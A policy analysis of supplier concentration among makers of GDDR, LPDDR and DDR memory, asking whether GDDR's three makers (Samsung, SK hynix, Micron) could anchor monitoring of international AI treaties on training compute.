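# Supplier concentration in GDDR, LPDDR and DDR memory as a basis for monitoring AI treaties

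## Memory types and why AI treaties look at memory makers

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the working memory of computers, phones and the processors that train and run AI models. Three firms, Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make most of the world's supply. Researchers who draft international agreements on AI are interested in such firms because inspectors can watch a few factories more easily than thousands of data centres. Their drafts single out one kind of DRAM, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor in most leading AI chips.

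Other AI chips use other kinds of memory. The same three firms make graphics memory (GDDR). Those three and several others, including CXMT in China, make low-power memory (LPDDR) and the ordinary memory used in PCs and servers (DDR). The question is whether treaty monitors could track AI hardware better through GDDR's three makers than through the makers of LPDDR and DDR.

### What DRAM does in an AI chip

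An AI processor, or accelerator, has to fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them. Most of these numbers are the model's weights, the billions of values set by training. The processor has a small amount of very fast memory of its own (SRAM), but a large language model does not fit there, so the weights are stored in DRAM and sent to the processor whenever it needs them. Two companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to do without DRAM by filling very large chips with SRAM. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that language models soon became too large for those chips and that both companies had to add external DRAM. A builder who wants to run large models can therefore avoid HBM, which is one type of DRAM, but can hardly avoid DRAM altogether.

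Bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can move per second, matters most when a model writes its answer. Before that, in a phase that engineers call prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt at once. One reading of the weights serves many tokens (word fragments), so arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Training resembles prefill in this respect. In the decode phase the model produces its reply one token at a time, and for each token a conventional model has to read all its weights again, along with the key-value cache, a stored record of the text so far. The time per token is then roughly

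t ≈ (W + K) / B

where W is the size of the weights, K the size of the cache and B the bandwidth.

A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes (GB), ignoring the cache. NVIDIA's H100, whose HBM moves 3,350 GB per second, would need about 5 milliseconds per token to read those weights. NVIDIA's L4, a cheaper data-centre card whose GDDR6 memory moves 300 GB per second, would need about 53 milliseconds.

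Real chips fall short of the formula, especially fast ones. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of this size on four NVIDIA cards, with one request at a time. The L4 reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth and the H100 only 27%, so the H100's elevenfold advantage on paper shrank to less than fourfold. Slow memory therefore slows such work less than data sheets suggest. This may not hold for large models serving many users at once, which would keep an H100 much busier.

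An operator can put up with slow memory by waiting longer, but still needs enough capacity to hold the model's weights. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) points out that the model, not the buyer, determines this requirement. A model with 500 billion weights at one byte each takes up 500 GB. An H100 holds 80 GB, so the weights alone fill more than six of them. Ma and Patterson expect demand for capacity to grow. Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative blocks of weights (256 in DeepSeek-V3) and use only some of them for each token, but all of them must fit in memory. Long documents and long chains of reasoning also enlarge the cache.

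Memory has also improved more slowly than processors. According to Ma and Patterson, the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that memory now limits the speed of language models more than arithmetic does.

### The four types

JEDEC, an industry body with more than 350 member companies, publishes the standards for all four types. The table shows a recent generation of each. Speeds per pin are in gigabits per second (Gb/s), and total bandwidth is in gigabytes per second (GB/s). A byte is eight bits.

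| Type | Width of data connection | Speed per pin | Peak bandwidth | How it is attached | Usual products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | 2,048 bits per stack | up to 8 Gb/s | about 2,000 GB/s per stack | Stack of dies beside the processor, inside the same package | Leading AI accelerators |
| GDDR7 | 32 bits per chip | 32 Gb/s at first, 48 Gb/s at most | 128 to 192 GB/s per chip | Single chips soldered around the processor | Graphics cards, some AI cards |
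| LPDDR6 | 24 bits per die | 10.7 to 14.4 Gb/s | 28.5 to 38.4 GB/s per die | Usually soldered close to the processor | Phones, laptops, some AI chips and servers |
| DDR5 | 64 bits per module | up to 9.2 Gb/s | about 74 GB/s per module | Plug-in modules in sockets | PCs and servers |

The HBM4 figures come from JEDEC. For GDDR7, the bandwidth of 192 GB/s per chip comes from JEDEC and the speeds per pin come from HotHardware's *JEDEC Finalizes GDDR7 Spec With A Massive Bandwidth Boost For Next-Gen GPUs*; the width follows from these. The LPDDR6 width comes from JEDEC and its speeds from Notebookcheck's *JEDEC releases LPDDR6 standard*. Its bandwidth is slightly less than width times speed because some bits carry error checks and other overhead. The DDR5 speed is the fastest that JEDEC's module data standard supports. Server modules now in development are meant to reach 12.8 Gb/s, according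 to StorageNewsletter.

GDDR reaches high bandwidth with fast pins, while HBM uses many slower ones. A GDDR7 pin runs four to six times as fast as an HBM4 pin, but an HBM4 stack has 64 times as many data lines as a GDDR7 chip. An ordinary circuit board has no room for that much wiring, so manufacturers mount the HBM stacks and the processor side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine connections. This is called 2.5D packaging, and GDDR does not need it. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, calls its version CoWoS.

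LPDDR and DDR offer plenty of capacity but little bandwidth. Ma and Patterson compare an HBM4 stack (48 GB, 1,638 GB/s, 40 watts) with a module of the older LPDDR5 (16 GB, 51 GB/s, 3 watts) and a DDR5 module (64 GB, 51 GB/s, 12 watts). Matching the HBM4 stack's bandwidth would take 32 modules of either kind. The LPDDR5 modules would hold 512 GB and draw 96 watts, while the DDR5 modules would hold about 2,000 GB and draw 384 watts. Nine to thirteen GDDR7 chips would provide the same bandwidth, depending on their speed.

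HBM is also getting more expensive. According to Ma and Patterson, its price per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while the price of DDR4, an older standard memory, fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. All memory prices jumped in 2026, but they expect the two trends to diverge again. A builder therefore has reasons to consider alternatives to HBM even where no treaty applies.

### One factory, several types

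Memory makers build DRAM in layers on silicon wafers, then cut each wafer into dies. Machines project the pattern of each layer through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit design. The masks set a die's data lines, the circuits that drive them and the arrangement of its storage cells. These features determine the memory type, so nobody can turn a finished DDR die into a GDDR die.

The factory (fab) is far more flexible, because storage cells work the same way in all four types and the same machines can make them. To switch types, a maker loads a different set of masks and adjusts the process. HBM needs extra steps, because its dies must have vertical connections through the silicon before another line can stack them. A firm's total DRAM output therefore reveals little about how much it made of any one type, so an inspector who counts wafers also has to know which masks the fab used.

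Packaging can blur the boundary between memory types later in production. JEDEC has prepared a standard called SPHBM4 that places the same DRAM dies as HBM4 on a different base die, so that the stack can sit on an ordinary organic substrate. Inspectors who watched only advanced packaging plants could miss accelerators that use SPHBM4, but inspectors at the DRAM makers would still see the dies.

### What treaty proposals ask of memory makers

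The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations a processor performs) and monitor those above 10^22. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

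Such limits do little if new chips can reach undeclared buildings. Article VI of the draft therefore has the coalition track each AI chip from manufacture to installation. The steps to monitor include the production of HBM and logic chips (the processors themselves), testing, packaging and assembly. A plant must stop making AI chips if the coalition cannot track its production. Scher and colleagues argue in their notes that this is practical because two or three companies dominate HBM, and because inspectors could recognise current AI chips by features such as a large amount of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. They present these features as a description of current chips only, since designs change. The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It has nearly the same notes, so it adds no independent support.

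Inspectors could also use a count of HBM stacks to calculate the maximum number of accelerators that could have been built. Ma and Patterson list NVIDIA's Rubin processor as having eight stacks. If the world's fabs had made 800,000 suitable stacks, inspectors would know that manufacturers could have built at most 100,000 Rubins.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts more emphasis on monitoring chip production. It divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. As the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden chips is the first of these tasks to fail. Satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough power for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Hundreds of thousands of existing chips, perhaps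 millions, have no known owner. If monitors could account for all new production, they would need to search only for chips that predate the agreement.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider such tracking feasible because a few firms control the supply chain. They name four concentrated steps: advanced packaging at TSMC, HBM production by its three makers, advanced logic chip production at TSMC, and the supply of lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. In the worst case, governments could halt production at these few sites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only accelerators. They exclude consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, and do not settle whether such chips could support a violation.

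Memory plays a smaller role in two other proposals. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) adopt the US export-control definition of an AI chip, which is based on total performance, performance density and whether the seller markets the chip for data centres. They warn that gaming chips would pose major problems for verification if somebody could pool them for a large training run, although they expect whistleblowers or intelligence services to notice the attempt. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, names ASML and TSMC, but no memory maker, in its discussion of choke points in the supply of AI hardware.

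Memory comes second because most of these rules limit training, which depends more on arithmetic than decoding does. Scher and colleagues also judge operations per second more important than HBM. Training still needs a lot of memory capacity, because the chips have to hold gradients and other working values as well as the weights. Memory makers could tell monitors how many large AI systems the world's memory supply allows, but not what anyone does with those systems.

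### Accelerators without HBM

The L4 is an AI chip sold without HBM, and the memory industry is preparing for more such chips. JEDEC lists AI among the uses of GDDR7, and in April 2026 it announced plans to extend LPDDR6 from mobile devices to some data-centre and accelerated computing (JEDEC, 2026). *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* makes the commercial case for an accelerator with less computing power, more memory capacity and deliberately lower memory bandwidth, partly because HBM and its packaging are scarce. The paper does not prove that such a chip would sell, and the leading accelerators still use HBM.

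An accelerator with GDDR needs neither HBM nor the packaging that joins HBM to a processor, so a treaty can't control it at two of Koopmanschap and Barten's four concentrated steps. The other two, logic production and lithography, remain, but they may give outside inspectors less assurance where a country makes its own processors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging domestic supply chain for AI chips.

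Their draft partly covers such hardware. Its definition of an AI chip includes hardware repurposed for AI, and its 1,280 GB limit on undeclared clusters applies to memory of any type. That is the amount of memory on 16 H100s, 20 of the largest HBM4 stacks or 320 of the largest GDDR7 chips. But inspectors can apply the limit only to clusters they have found. HBM is the only memory type in Article VI's list of production steps, so monitors who followed that list would see no record of the GDDR or LPDDR that went into a hidden machine.

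Scher and colleagues leave the full list to an annex, and negotiators could add GDDR, LPDDR and DDR to it with a single line. Whether this would help depends on who makes each type. Three firms make GDDR, while a larger group that includes a Chinese producer makes LPDDR and DDR.

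## What supplier concentration measures and what monitoring needs

"Few suppliers" can mean at least five things: few firms, large market shares, few fabs, few governments with authority over those fabs, or a small share of output that inspectors cannot reach. Supply can be concentrated in one of these senses but not in others, so fewer makers do not always mean fewer places to inspect. The measure economists use most is a poor guide for a treaty monitor.

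### Firms, fabs and governments

The number of suppliers depends on how the market is defined. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names only three memory suppliers to the US market: Micron, SK hynix and Samsung. More firms sell worldwide, and a monitor has to count them all because a hidden project can buy from anyone willing to sell.

The number of suppliers can also change as firms enter the market. The US Department of Justice's *1997 Merger Guidelines*, since replaced, also counted firms that did not yet make a product but would start quickly, and at little unrecoverable cost, if its price rose slightly. A treaty monitor would need a broader test, since a government that wants uninspected memory can pay a firm to start production at a loss.

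Supplier concentration doesn't show how many fabs inspectors would have to visit, since three firms may run five fabs or fifty. Some arms treaties have allowed fairly light inspection of factories. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of certain former missile plants for thirteen years. The inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Scher and colleagues concede that chips are harder to monitor because their appearance reveals little about what they do. Inspectors monitoring memory production would probably have to work inside the fabs, so each additional fab would add to the cost.

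The government of the country where a fab is located can also refuse entry to inspectors. SK hynix is a South Korean firm, but it makes roughly 40% of its DRAM in Wuxi, China, according to RCR Wireless' *US mulls conditional chip approvals for Korean firms*. The United States has influence there too, because the plant uses American tools. For years it let SK hynix and Samsung ship supplies to their Chinese fabs under standing waivers. Deccan Chronicle's *US Weighs Annual China Chip Supply Approvals for Samsung, Hynix* reports that the firms had made security and monitoring commitments in return. The Trump administration revoked the waivers in 2025 and proposed yearly approvals instead. South Korea, the United States and China therefore all have some influence over the Wuxi plant, but only China can let foreign inspectors in.

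A government can accept inspections without signing a treaty. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

### Market shares and the small fourth firm

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in percent:

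HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with a single firm scores 100², or 10,000. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which scores 2,600. American competition authorities generally consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

The markets in this table are invented. The outside share is the part of output that comes from firms the monitors cannot inspect.

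| Invented market | Shares (percent) | HHI | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal firms, all inspected | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 3,333 | 0% |
| Three inspected firms and a small uninspected one | 32, 32, 31, 5 | 3,034 | 5% |
| One dominant inspected firm, two smaller ones and an uninspected one | 55, 20, 15, 10 | 3,750 | 10% |
| Three equal firms, one of which refuses inspectors | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 3,333 | 33% |

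The small firm, with 5% of the market, contributes 25 points to a total of 3,034. Its entry still lowers the index by 299 points, because the other three firms' shares shrink and their contribution falls by 324. The market with a dominant firm scores higher than the one with three equal firms, even though inspectors cannot see a tenth of its output. The index also does not measure whether a firm refuses to admit inspectors. The official threshold does not help either, because no market with four firms can score below 2,500.

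The index is meant to help competition authorities judge whether firms have the power to raise prices, and a firm with 5% of the market usually has little. For a monitor, the same firm may be the most important of the four, because people running a secret project can avoid the three suppliers whose sales records are open to inspection if the fourth will sell to them.

How much the fourth firm matters depends on the size of the project. Let Q be the world's yearly output of a memory type, o the outside share and D the amount of memory that a forbidden project needs. Uninspected firms can supply the whole project within a year if

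o × Q ≥ D

Suppose Q is 100 million GB a year and the outside share is 5%, so that uninspected firms make 5 million GB a year. A cluster with the computing power and memory of 160 H100s, ten times the largest that the draft by Scher and colleagues lets anyone keep undeclared, would need 12,800 GB, or about 0.26% of those firms' yearly output. To keep them from making that much in a year, monitors would have to get the outside share below 0.013%, which in practice means inspecting every maker. A project with the memory of 100,000 H100s would need 8 million GB, which the uninspected firms couldn't make in one year but could stockpile in two. A small outside share is tolerable if the treaty only has to prevent very large projects from being built quickly, but it would nearly defeat a treaty that has to stop small ones.

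Even HBM, the memory that treaty drafts rely on, does not automatically pass the stricter test. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, three companies control 97% of HBM wafer production, which leaves about 3% to others.

Unlike the HHI, the outside share depends on the treaty as well as the market. If China joined and opened CXMT's fabs to inspectors, the outside share of LPDDR and DDR would fall sharply, though every firm's market share would stay the same. A memory type made only by the three large firms could still have an outside share if China kept inspectors out of Wuxi. For example, if SK hynix made a third of the world's supply of that type and 40% of its output came from Wuxi, monitors would be unable to track about 13% of world output of that type.

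### Denying supply and observing it

Writers on supply chains call a concentrated step a chokepoint, and are usually thinking of how it could be used to cut off supply. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that losing one input can halt production far downstream, even when every other component is available. Its clearest example is ASML, whose lithography machines are needed to make the most advanced chips.

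A treaty monitor mainly needs to observe. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) distinguishes between collecting information from a global network (the panopticon effect) and cutting others off from it (the chokepoint effect). States with authority over the network's hubs may be able to do either. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies can do both as long as they agree. In internet communications, the United States can oblige the hub companies to hand over information, but it has no domestic institutions that would let it demand another country's exclusion.

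Governments can keep a country from making the most advanced chips by withholding ASML's machines. But a record that a fab received a machine doesn't show which chips the fab later makes with it, or who buys them.

Like the internet, GDDR might be easier to monitor than to cut off. Most of it goes into graphics cards, so a government that stopped production to starve one hidden AI project would also cut off gamers and designers. Asking the makers for sales records would be far less disruptive. But the draft treaty and Koopmanschap and Barten's proposal both rely on halting chip production where monitoring fails, and governments would hesitate to carry out that threat against a consumer product.

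Gaps in coverage also weaken monitoring more than they weaken the power to withhold supply. Governments that withhold 95% of a product still slow down a large project that depends on it, but monitors who see 95% of the sales can't rule out that a hidden project bought some of the rest.

A dominant supplier also doesn't necessarily know who its customers are. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023. Orders from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, therefore had to go to TSMC, but Huawei allegedly placed them through front companies and obtained more than 2 million chips.

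Farrell and Newman examine how states exploit their position against others, whereas treaty monitoring would depend on consent. Harack and colleagues call this cooperative verification, in which one state tries to show that it is complying and the other examines the evidence. While the treaty holds, inspectors could work in countries that their own governments do not control. If a country withdrew, the others would have only the information they could obtain from firms under their own authority, so it still matters which governments have authority over which firms.

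### Early and reliable warning

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, say that verification should very probably detect a violation, and do so before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Two of their ten methods could involve memory makers directly. Inspectors can visit chip fabs to check how much the fabs produce, and governments can search customs data for unexplained surges in imports of critical components. The paper also lists ways around customs checks, including local manufacture and the use of older chips. Memory from a domestic maker would not appear in import records either.

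Monitors may have little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, working at half their peak rate, would need about two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP at which their ban begins. The cluster of 160 would need about ten weeks. If memory makers reported their sales every quarter, monitors could learn of a missing delivery after the training run was over. The builder also has to turn the memory into working machines, which gives monitors more time, but how much depends on whether the builder already has the processors and circuit boards.

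Memory is monitorable here if inspectors can account for output and deliveries well enough to notice a diversion that matters. A diversion is a delivery of memory, declared or not, to an AI project hidden from inspectors. The treaty determines how large a diversion matters and how quickly inspectors must notice it. The same sales records could be good enough for a treaty with a threshold of 100,000 accelerators and useless for one with a threshold of 160.

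### The argument for GDDR in five premises

No published treaty proposal appears to depend on the makers of GDDR. The draft by Scher and colleagues singles out HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include tracking chip production and three include inspecting chip fabs, but no category in the comparison is specific to memory.

The case for GDDR is therefore a reconstruction. It takes the reasoning that these authors apply to HBM and to AI chips in general, and extends it to another memory type:

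1. Only three firms make GDDR, while more firms make LPDDR and DDR.
2. No new GDDR maker will appear soon or unseen.
3. A builder who avoids HBM needs GDDR.
4. The three firms can account for their output and their buyers.
5. A diversion that matters would stand out.

If all five are true, a hidden AI project without HBM has to get GDDR from one of three firms, and monitors at those firms would notice. Monitoring LPDDR and DDR makers would not give the same assurance, because the project could get memory from a maker that the monitors do not inspect.

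If a fourth firm already makes GDDR out of the inspectors' reach, a hidden project can buy from it, and the other three firms' records will look normal. GDDR would also have no advantage for monitoring over LPDDR and DDR if only the same three firms made those too. Koopmanschap and Barten make the corresponding claim for HBM and its three producers.

If a new firm can start making GDDR within a few years, monitors will lose their hold on the supply while the treaty is still in force. Scher and colleagues describe the AI chip supply chain as "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate." Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a fab for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly today, but they expect this obstacle to weaken as smaller amounts of computing become dangerous.

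Both arguments are about secrecy and AI chips as a whole. A firm that openly began making GDDR in a country closed to inspectors would damage monitoring as much as one that did so secretly. It might not need a new fab, since an existing DRAM fab can switch from one memory type to another.

**The need for GDDR.** If builders can manage with LPDDR or DDR, they can avoid the three firms, and even perfect records of GDDR would not cover their machines. No one in the treaty literature seems to have argued that LPDDR and DDR are inadequate. AI Frontiers calls HBM "effectively mandatory" for high-performance accelerators and says every major AI chip maker, including Huawei, uses it. That is a good reason to monitor HBM but a weaker one to monitor GDDR, because a builder who has given up HBM has already accepted slower memory and may accept an even slower kind. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*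 even suggests there is a market for accelerators with deliberately low bandwidth.

If the three firms know how much GDDR they made but lose track of it after the first sale, monitors can calculate how much exists without knowing where it is. Wasil and colleagues expect fab inspections to establish quantities, which supports the assumption that the firms know their output. TSMC's experience with Huawei is evidence against the assumption that they lose track of it after the first sale.

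The draft by Scher and colleagues might not require anyone to record who buys GDDR inside China or the United States unless negotiators list it among the hardware to be tracked. The draft does not restrict sales of advanced non-AI chips between treaty members, and it defines "advanced" broadly enough that modern memory would probably qualify.

**Diversions that stand out.** Even complete and honest records are of little use for detecting a diversion smaller than their ordinary errors. Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about tracking new AI chips, because monitors would follow each one individually from the fab to a controlled facility. They grant that theft in transit gets easier when fewer chips are needed, but find no cluster size at which tracking fails. Their analysis, however, leaves out consumer graphics chips, the main use of GDDR.

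Harack and colleagues plan for a harder case, in which developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart expect violators to be well-resourced states, which could spread their purchases over many buyers and several years. Under either assumption, monitors have to notice smaller diversions.

GDDR can be a better basis for monitoring than LPDDR or DDR even if the premises about output, buyers and diversions hold imperfectly, because monitoring the other two types would involve the same difficulties across more firms and products. But the premise that builders need GDDR must hold fully, because better records at the three firms do not help if a hidden project never buys from them.

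## GDDR and its three makers

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all sell GDDR7, the current generation of graphics memory, and no other firm appears to make it. They are also the only established makers of GDDR6, an older generation that is still on the market. Monitors have to count the makers of each generation separately, because GDDR6 and GDDR7 can't replace each other. According to Micron's *GDDR7 graphics memory*, GDDR7 needs a new kind of memory controller, the part of a processor that operates the memory. Someone with a stock of processors designed for GDDR6 therefore has to find GDDR6 for them.

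GDDR6 and GDDR7 differ in how each pin signals. A GDDR6 pin switches between two voltage levels, so each signal carries one bit. A GDDR7 pin uses three levels, so two signals in a row have nine possible combinations. Three bits need only eight, so GDDR7 can send three bits in every two signals, 1.5 times as much data as GDDR6. Micron's *Graphics memory* gives the bandwidth of a system with twelve memory chips as 672 to 960 GB/s for GDDR6 and 1,344 to 1,536 GB/s for GDDR7.

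### GDDR7 chips on sale

The table shows what each firm offered as of September 2026. The last column gives the manufacturing process generation. From oldest to newest, the generations are 1z, 1a, 1b (which Micron writes as 1β) and 1c.

| Maker | 2 GB chip | 3 GB chip | Fastest speed per pin announced | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | On sale | In mass production by November 2025 | 42.5 Gb/s | 1z for the 2 GB chip, 1b for the 3 GB chip |
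| SK hynix | On sale | On sale by February 2026 | 40 Gb/s, with 48 Gb/s in development | 1a for at least one die |
| Micron | Discontinued | In mass production by April 2026 | 36 Gb/s | 1β |

The two South Korean firms reached the 3 GB chip before Micron. Samsung announced its version in October 2024. A year later, its website listed a 28 Gb/s-per-pin model as in mass production, according to Wccftech's *Samsung Officially Starts Mass Producing 24 Gb GDDR7 Memory Chips*. Samsung was still sending customers trial chips of faster models. Tom's Hardware's *Micron joins the 3GB GDDR7 party, introduces 36 Gbps modules for GPUs* reported that NVIDIA was buying 3 GB chips from both South Korean firms by February 2026. In April, Micron was mass-producing a 28 Gb/s model and sending customers trial chips of a 32 Gb/s one, according to TrendForce's *Micron Enters 3GB GDDR7 Race* (2026).

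Until Micron started making 3 GB chips, builders could buy them from at most two firms. The same is now true of 2 GB chips. *Micron discontinues 2GB GDDR7 chips for gaming GPUs* (Uko, 2026) reported on 24 September that Micron was dropping that size, in which Samsung and SK hynix already led. Micron still makes other GDDR7 chips, so there are still three makers.

All three firms compete at the speeds that graphics cards actually use, so the advertised speeds make them look further apart than they are. Only Samsung has announced a chip faster than 40 Gb/s that it could soon sell. SK hynix planned to present the 48 Gb/s chip mentioned in TrendForce's *AI Memory Showdown* (2025) at an engineering conference in 2026. But NVIDIA's RTX 5080 runs its memory at 30 Gb/s and the more expensive RTX 5090 at 28 Gb/s, and Tom's Hardware sees little reason for anyone to buy faster chips yet.

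Inspectors would have to record chips and dies separately. Samsung's 3 GB chip contains two 12-gigabit dies, according to TechInsights' *Samsung K4VOF165ZC D1b 12 Gb GDDR7 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis*, and its 2 GB chip contains two 8-gigabit dies. An inspector who compared the number of dies made with the number of chips sold would wrongly conclude that half the dies were missing. The 1,280 GB that Scher and colleagues would allow in an undeclared cluster comes to 427 chips of 3 GB, or 854 of Samsung's dies. Chips of 4 GB may arrive in 2027 or 2028, according to a rumour reported by Silva in *GDDR7 roadmap may include 4GB and 6GB chips within two years*.

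### GDDR6 and GDDR6X

The evidence on GDDR6 is older and less complete. Micron lists it among its current products, at 14 to 20 Gb/s per pin. Samsung's *8Gb GDDR6 SGRAM C-die* (2020) is a datasheet for a 1 GB chip that Samsung first specified in 2018. SK hynix showed GDDR6-AiM, a version with built-in computing circuits, at the SC25 supercomputing conference in November 2025. All three firms have therefore made GDDR6, but these sources don't prove that Samsung and SK hynix still produce ordinary GDDR6 chips in 2026.

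GDDR6 chips are certainly still on sale. AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in graphics cards, chose GDDR6 for its latest generation, according to HotHardware's *SK Hynix Preps Higher-Capacity GDDR7 Memory Chips For Next-Gen GPUs*. The price of a 1 GB chip rose from $2.80 in late October 2025 to $8.40 by September 2026, according to DRAMeXchange price data in TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s DLSS 5 Could Boost Graphics DRAM Demand* (2026). If one of the three makers has quietly stopped making GDDR6, it matters little to a monitor, because that maker's records would still cover the chips it sold.

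Only Micron supplies GDDR6X, a faster variant of GDDR6. NVIDIA developed it with Micron as an exclusive product, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #GDDR7*. It uses four voltage levels, so each signal carries two bits, and Micron gives its speed as 19 to 24 Gb/s per pin. Monitors could cover all GDDR6X production by inspecting one firm, but this wouldn't delay a hidden project for long, because the builder could choose a processor that uses ordinary GDDR6 or GDDR7.

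### No public market shares

Nobody seems to have published each maker's share of the GDDR market outside paid reports. Mordor Intelligence's *GDDR7 Graphics Memory* offers a share analysis for $4,750. DIGITIMES's *Global top-3 memory maker status, 3Q 2025* (2025) names GDDR7 as a product in which the three firms compete, but the full text is also available only to buyers. TechPowerUp's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron Compete for GDDR7 Dominance* (2024) reports that the research firm Omdia expected graphics memory to grow from 7% of the DRAM market in 2022 to 15% by the end of 2024, but those figures don't show how supply is divided among the makers.

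One advertisement, reposted on Foriio, puts Micron's share of the GDDR6 market above 60%. The figure is best ignored, because the advertisement gives no data or method and includes a prediction that AMD's RDNA 4 cards will drive sales of GDDR7, although those cards use GDDR6.

The firms' shares of total DRAM sales are not a substitute for their shares of GDDR sales, because each firm splits its output differently among memory types. According to Avril Wu of TrendForce, NVIDIA buys HBM mainly from SK hynix, LPDDR mainly from Micron, and GDDR largely from Samsung (*NVIDIA Reportedly Taps Samsung to Double GDDR7 Supply*, TrendForce, 2025).

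KB Securities, a South Korean brokerage, went further than Wu. In September 2025 it expected Samsung to remain NVIDIA's exclusive supplier of GDDR7 for the time being, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics to Benefit from Nvidia's Expanded Adoption of GDDR7*. This was probably an exaggeration, because SK hynix had told investors a few weeks earlier that it was already supplying 2 GB GDDR7 chips for graphics processors, and HotHardware noted that only NVIDIA had moved to GDDR7 by then. Asia Business Daily also wrote that Samsung's GDDR7 accounted for a third of "all graphics DRAM", but it is unclear whether this meant a third of Samsung's own graphics memory or of the world's.

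The lead can also change quickly. In 2023 Micron was ahead in graphics memory and was NVIDIA's main source, according to igor'sLAB, but two years later Samsung had taken its place. If a treaty had assigned most of its inspectors to the leading firm, they would have had to move.

The HHI cannot be calculated without each firm's market share, though any market with only three firms counts as highly concentrated. The share of GDDR made outside inspectors' reach is harder to judge. If inspectors were shut out of even one plant, they would need to know how much GDDR it makes, and the firms do not publish this.

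### Plants and governments

Public sources rarely link a memory type to a particular fab. The table lists the places where the three firms make or might make GDDR.

| Maker | Location | Evidence of GDDR production |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Pyeongtaek, South Korea | KB Securities expected GDDR7 capacity there to more than double |
| SK hynix | Icheon, South Korea | Likely, but no public source names the fab |
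| SK hynix | Wuxi, China | Unknown; the plant runs a process that SK hynix uses for GDDR7 |
| Micron | Taiwan and Japan | Micron makes DRAM in both, and its range includes graphics memory |
| Micron | Idaho and New York, United States | Planned DRAM expansion, with no products named |

The entries for Micron come from Tom's Hardware's *Inside Micron's most advanced memory fab*, about a visit to Micron's plant in Taichung, Taiwan. The article lists GDDR6X among the products that use Micron's DRAM, but does not specify which plant makes which product. Samsung may also make graphics memory outside Pyeongtaek.

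Even without Wuxi, monitoring the three firms would involve at least four locations under three governments: South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. The United States also has authority over Micron as a company. South Korea's participation in the treaty would matter most, because Samsung and SK hynix are both based there. If it stayed out, monitors could lose access to both Pyeongtaek and Icheon and be left with only Micron.

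**Wuxi.** No public source appears to show whether SK hynix makes GDDR in China. Its Wuxi plant can process 180,000 to 190,000 wafers a month, according to a January 2026 article in the Korean newspaper ETNews, reposted on SemiWiki (2026). About 90% of that capacity now runs on the 1a process. The title of TechInsights' *SK hynix MDHD5722001 D1a 8 Gb GDDR7 Memory Floorplan Analysis* (2026) indicates that SK hynix has made at least one GDDR7 die on 1a, so the plant probably has the technology it would need to make GDDR.

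SK hynix appears to use its Wuxi fab for products other than graphics memory. In 2023 it was concentrating on DDR3 and DDR4 there, according to TrendForce research in Evertiq's *SK Hynix to expand Wuxi fab legacy production capacity*. That was before the upgrade to 1a, so it is weak evidence about the plant today. According to the ETNews article, SK hynix makes general-purpose memory in China and its most advanced memory in South Korea, and is expected to introduce the newer 1c process mainly at two Icheon fabs, M14 and M16. TechInsights' *SK hynix D1c DRAM Node Analysis* lists future GDDR7 among the products expected to use 1c. SK hynix may therefore be moving graphics memory production further from Wuxi, if it ever made any there.

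Wuxi could thus make anywhere from none to nearly all of SK hynix's GDDR, and probably makes close to none. Inspectors would still have to check, because a DRAM plant that makes no GDDR one year could switch to it the next. For the same reason, they would have to inspect every plant where the three firms *could* make GDDR.

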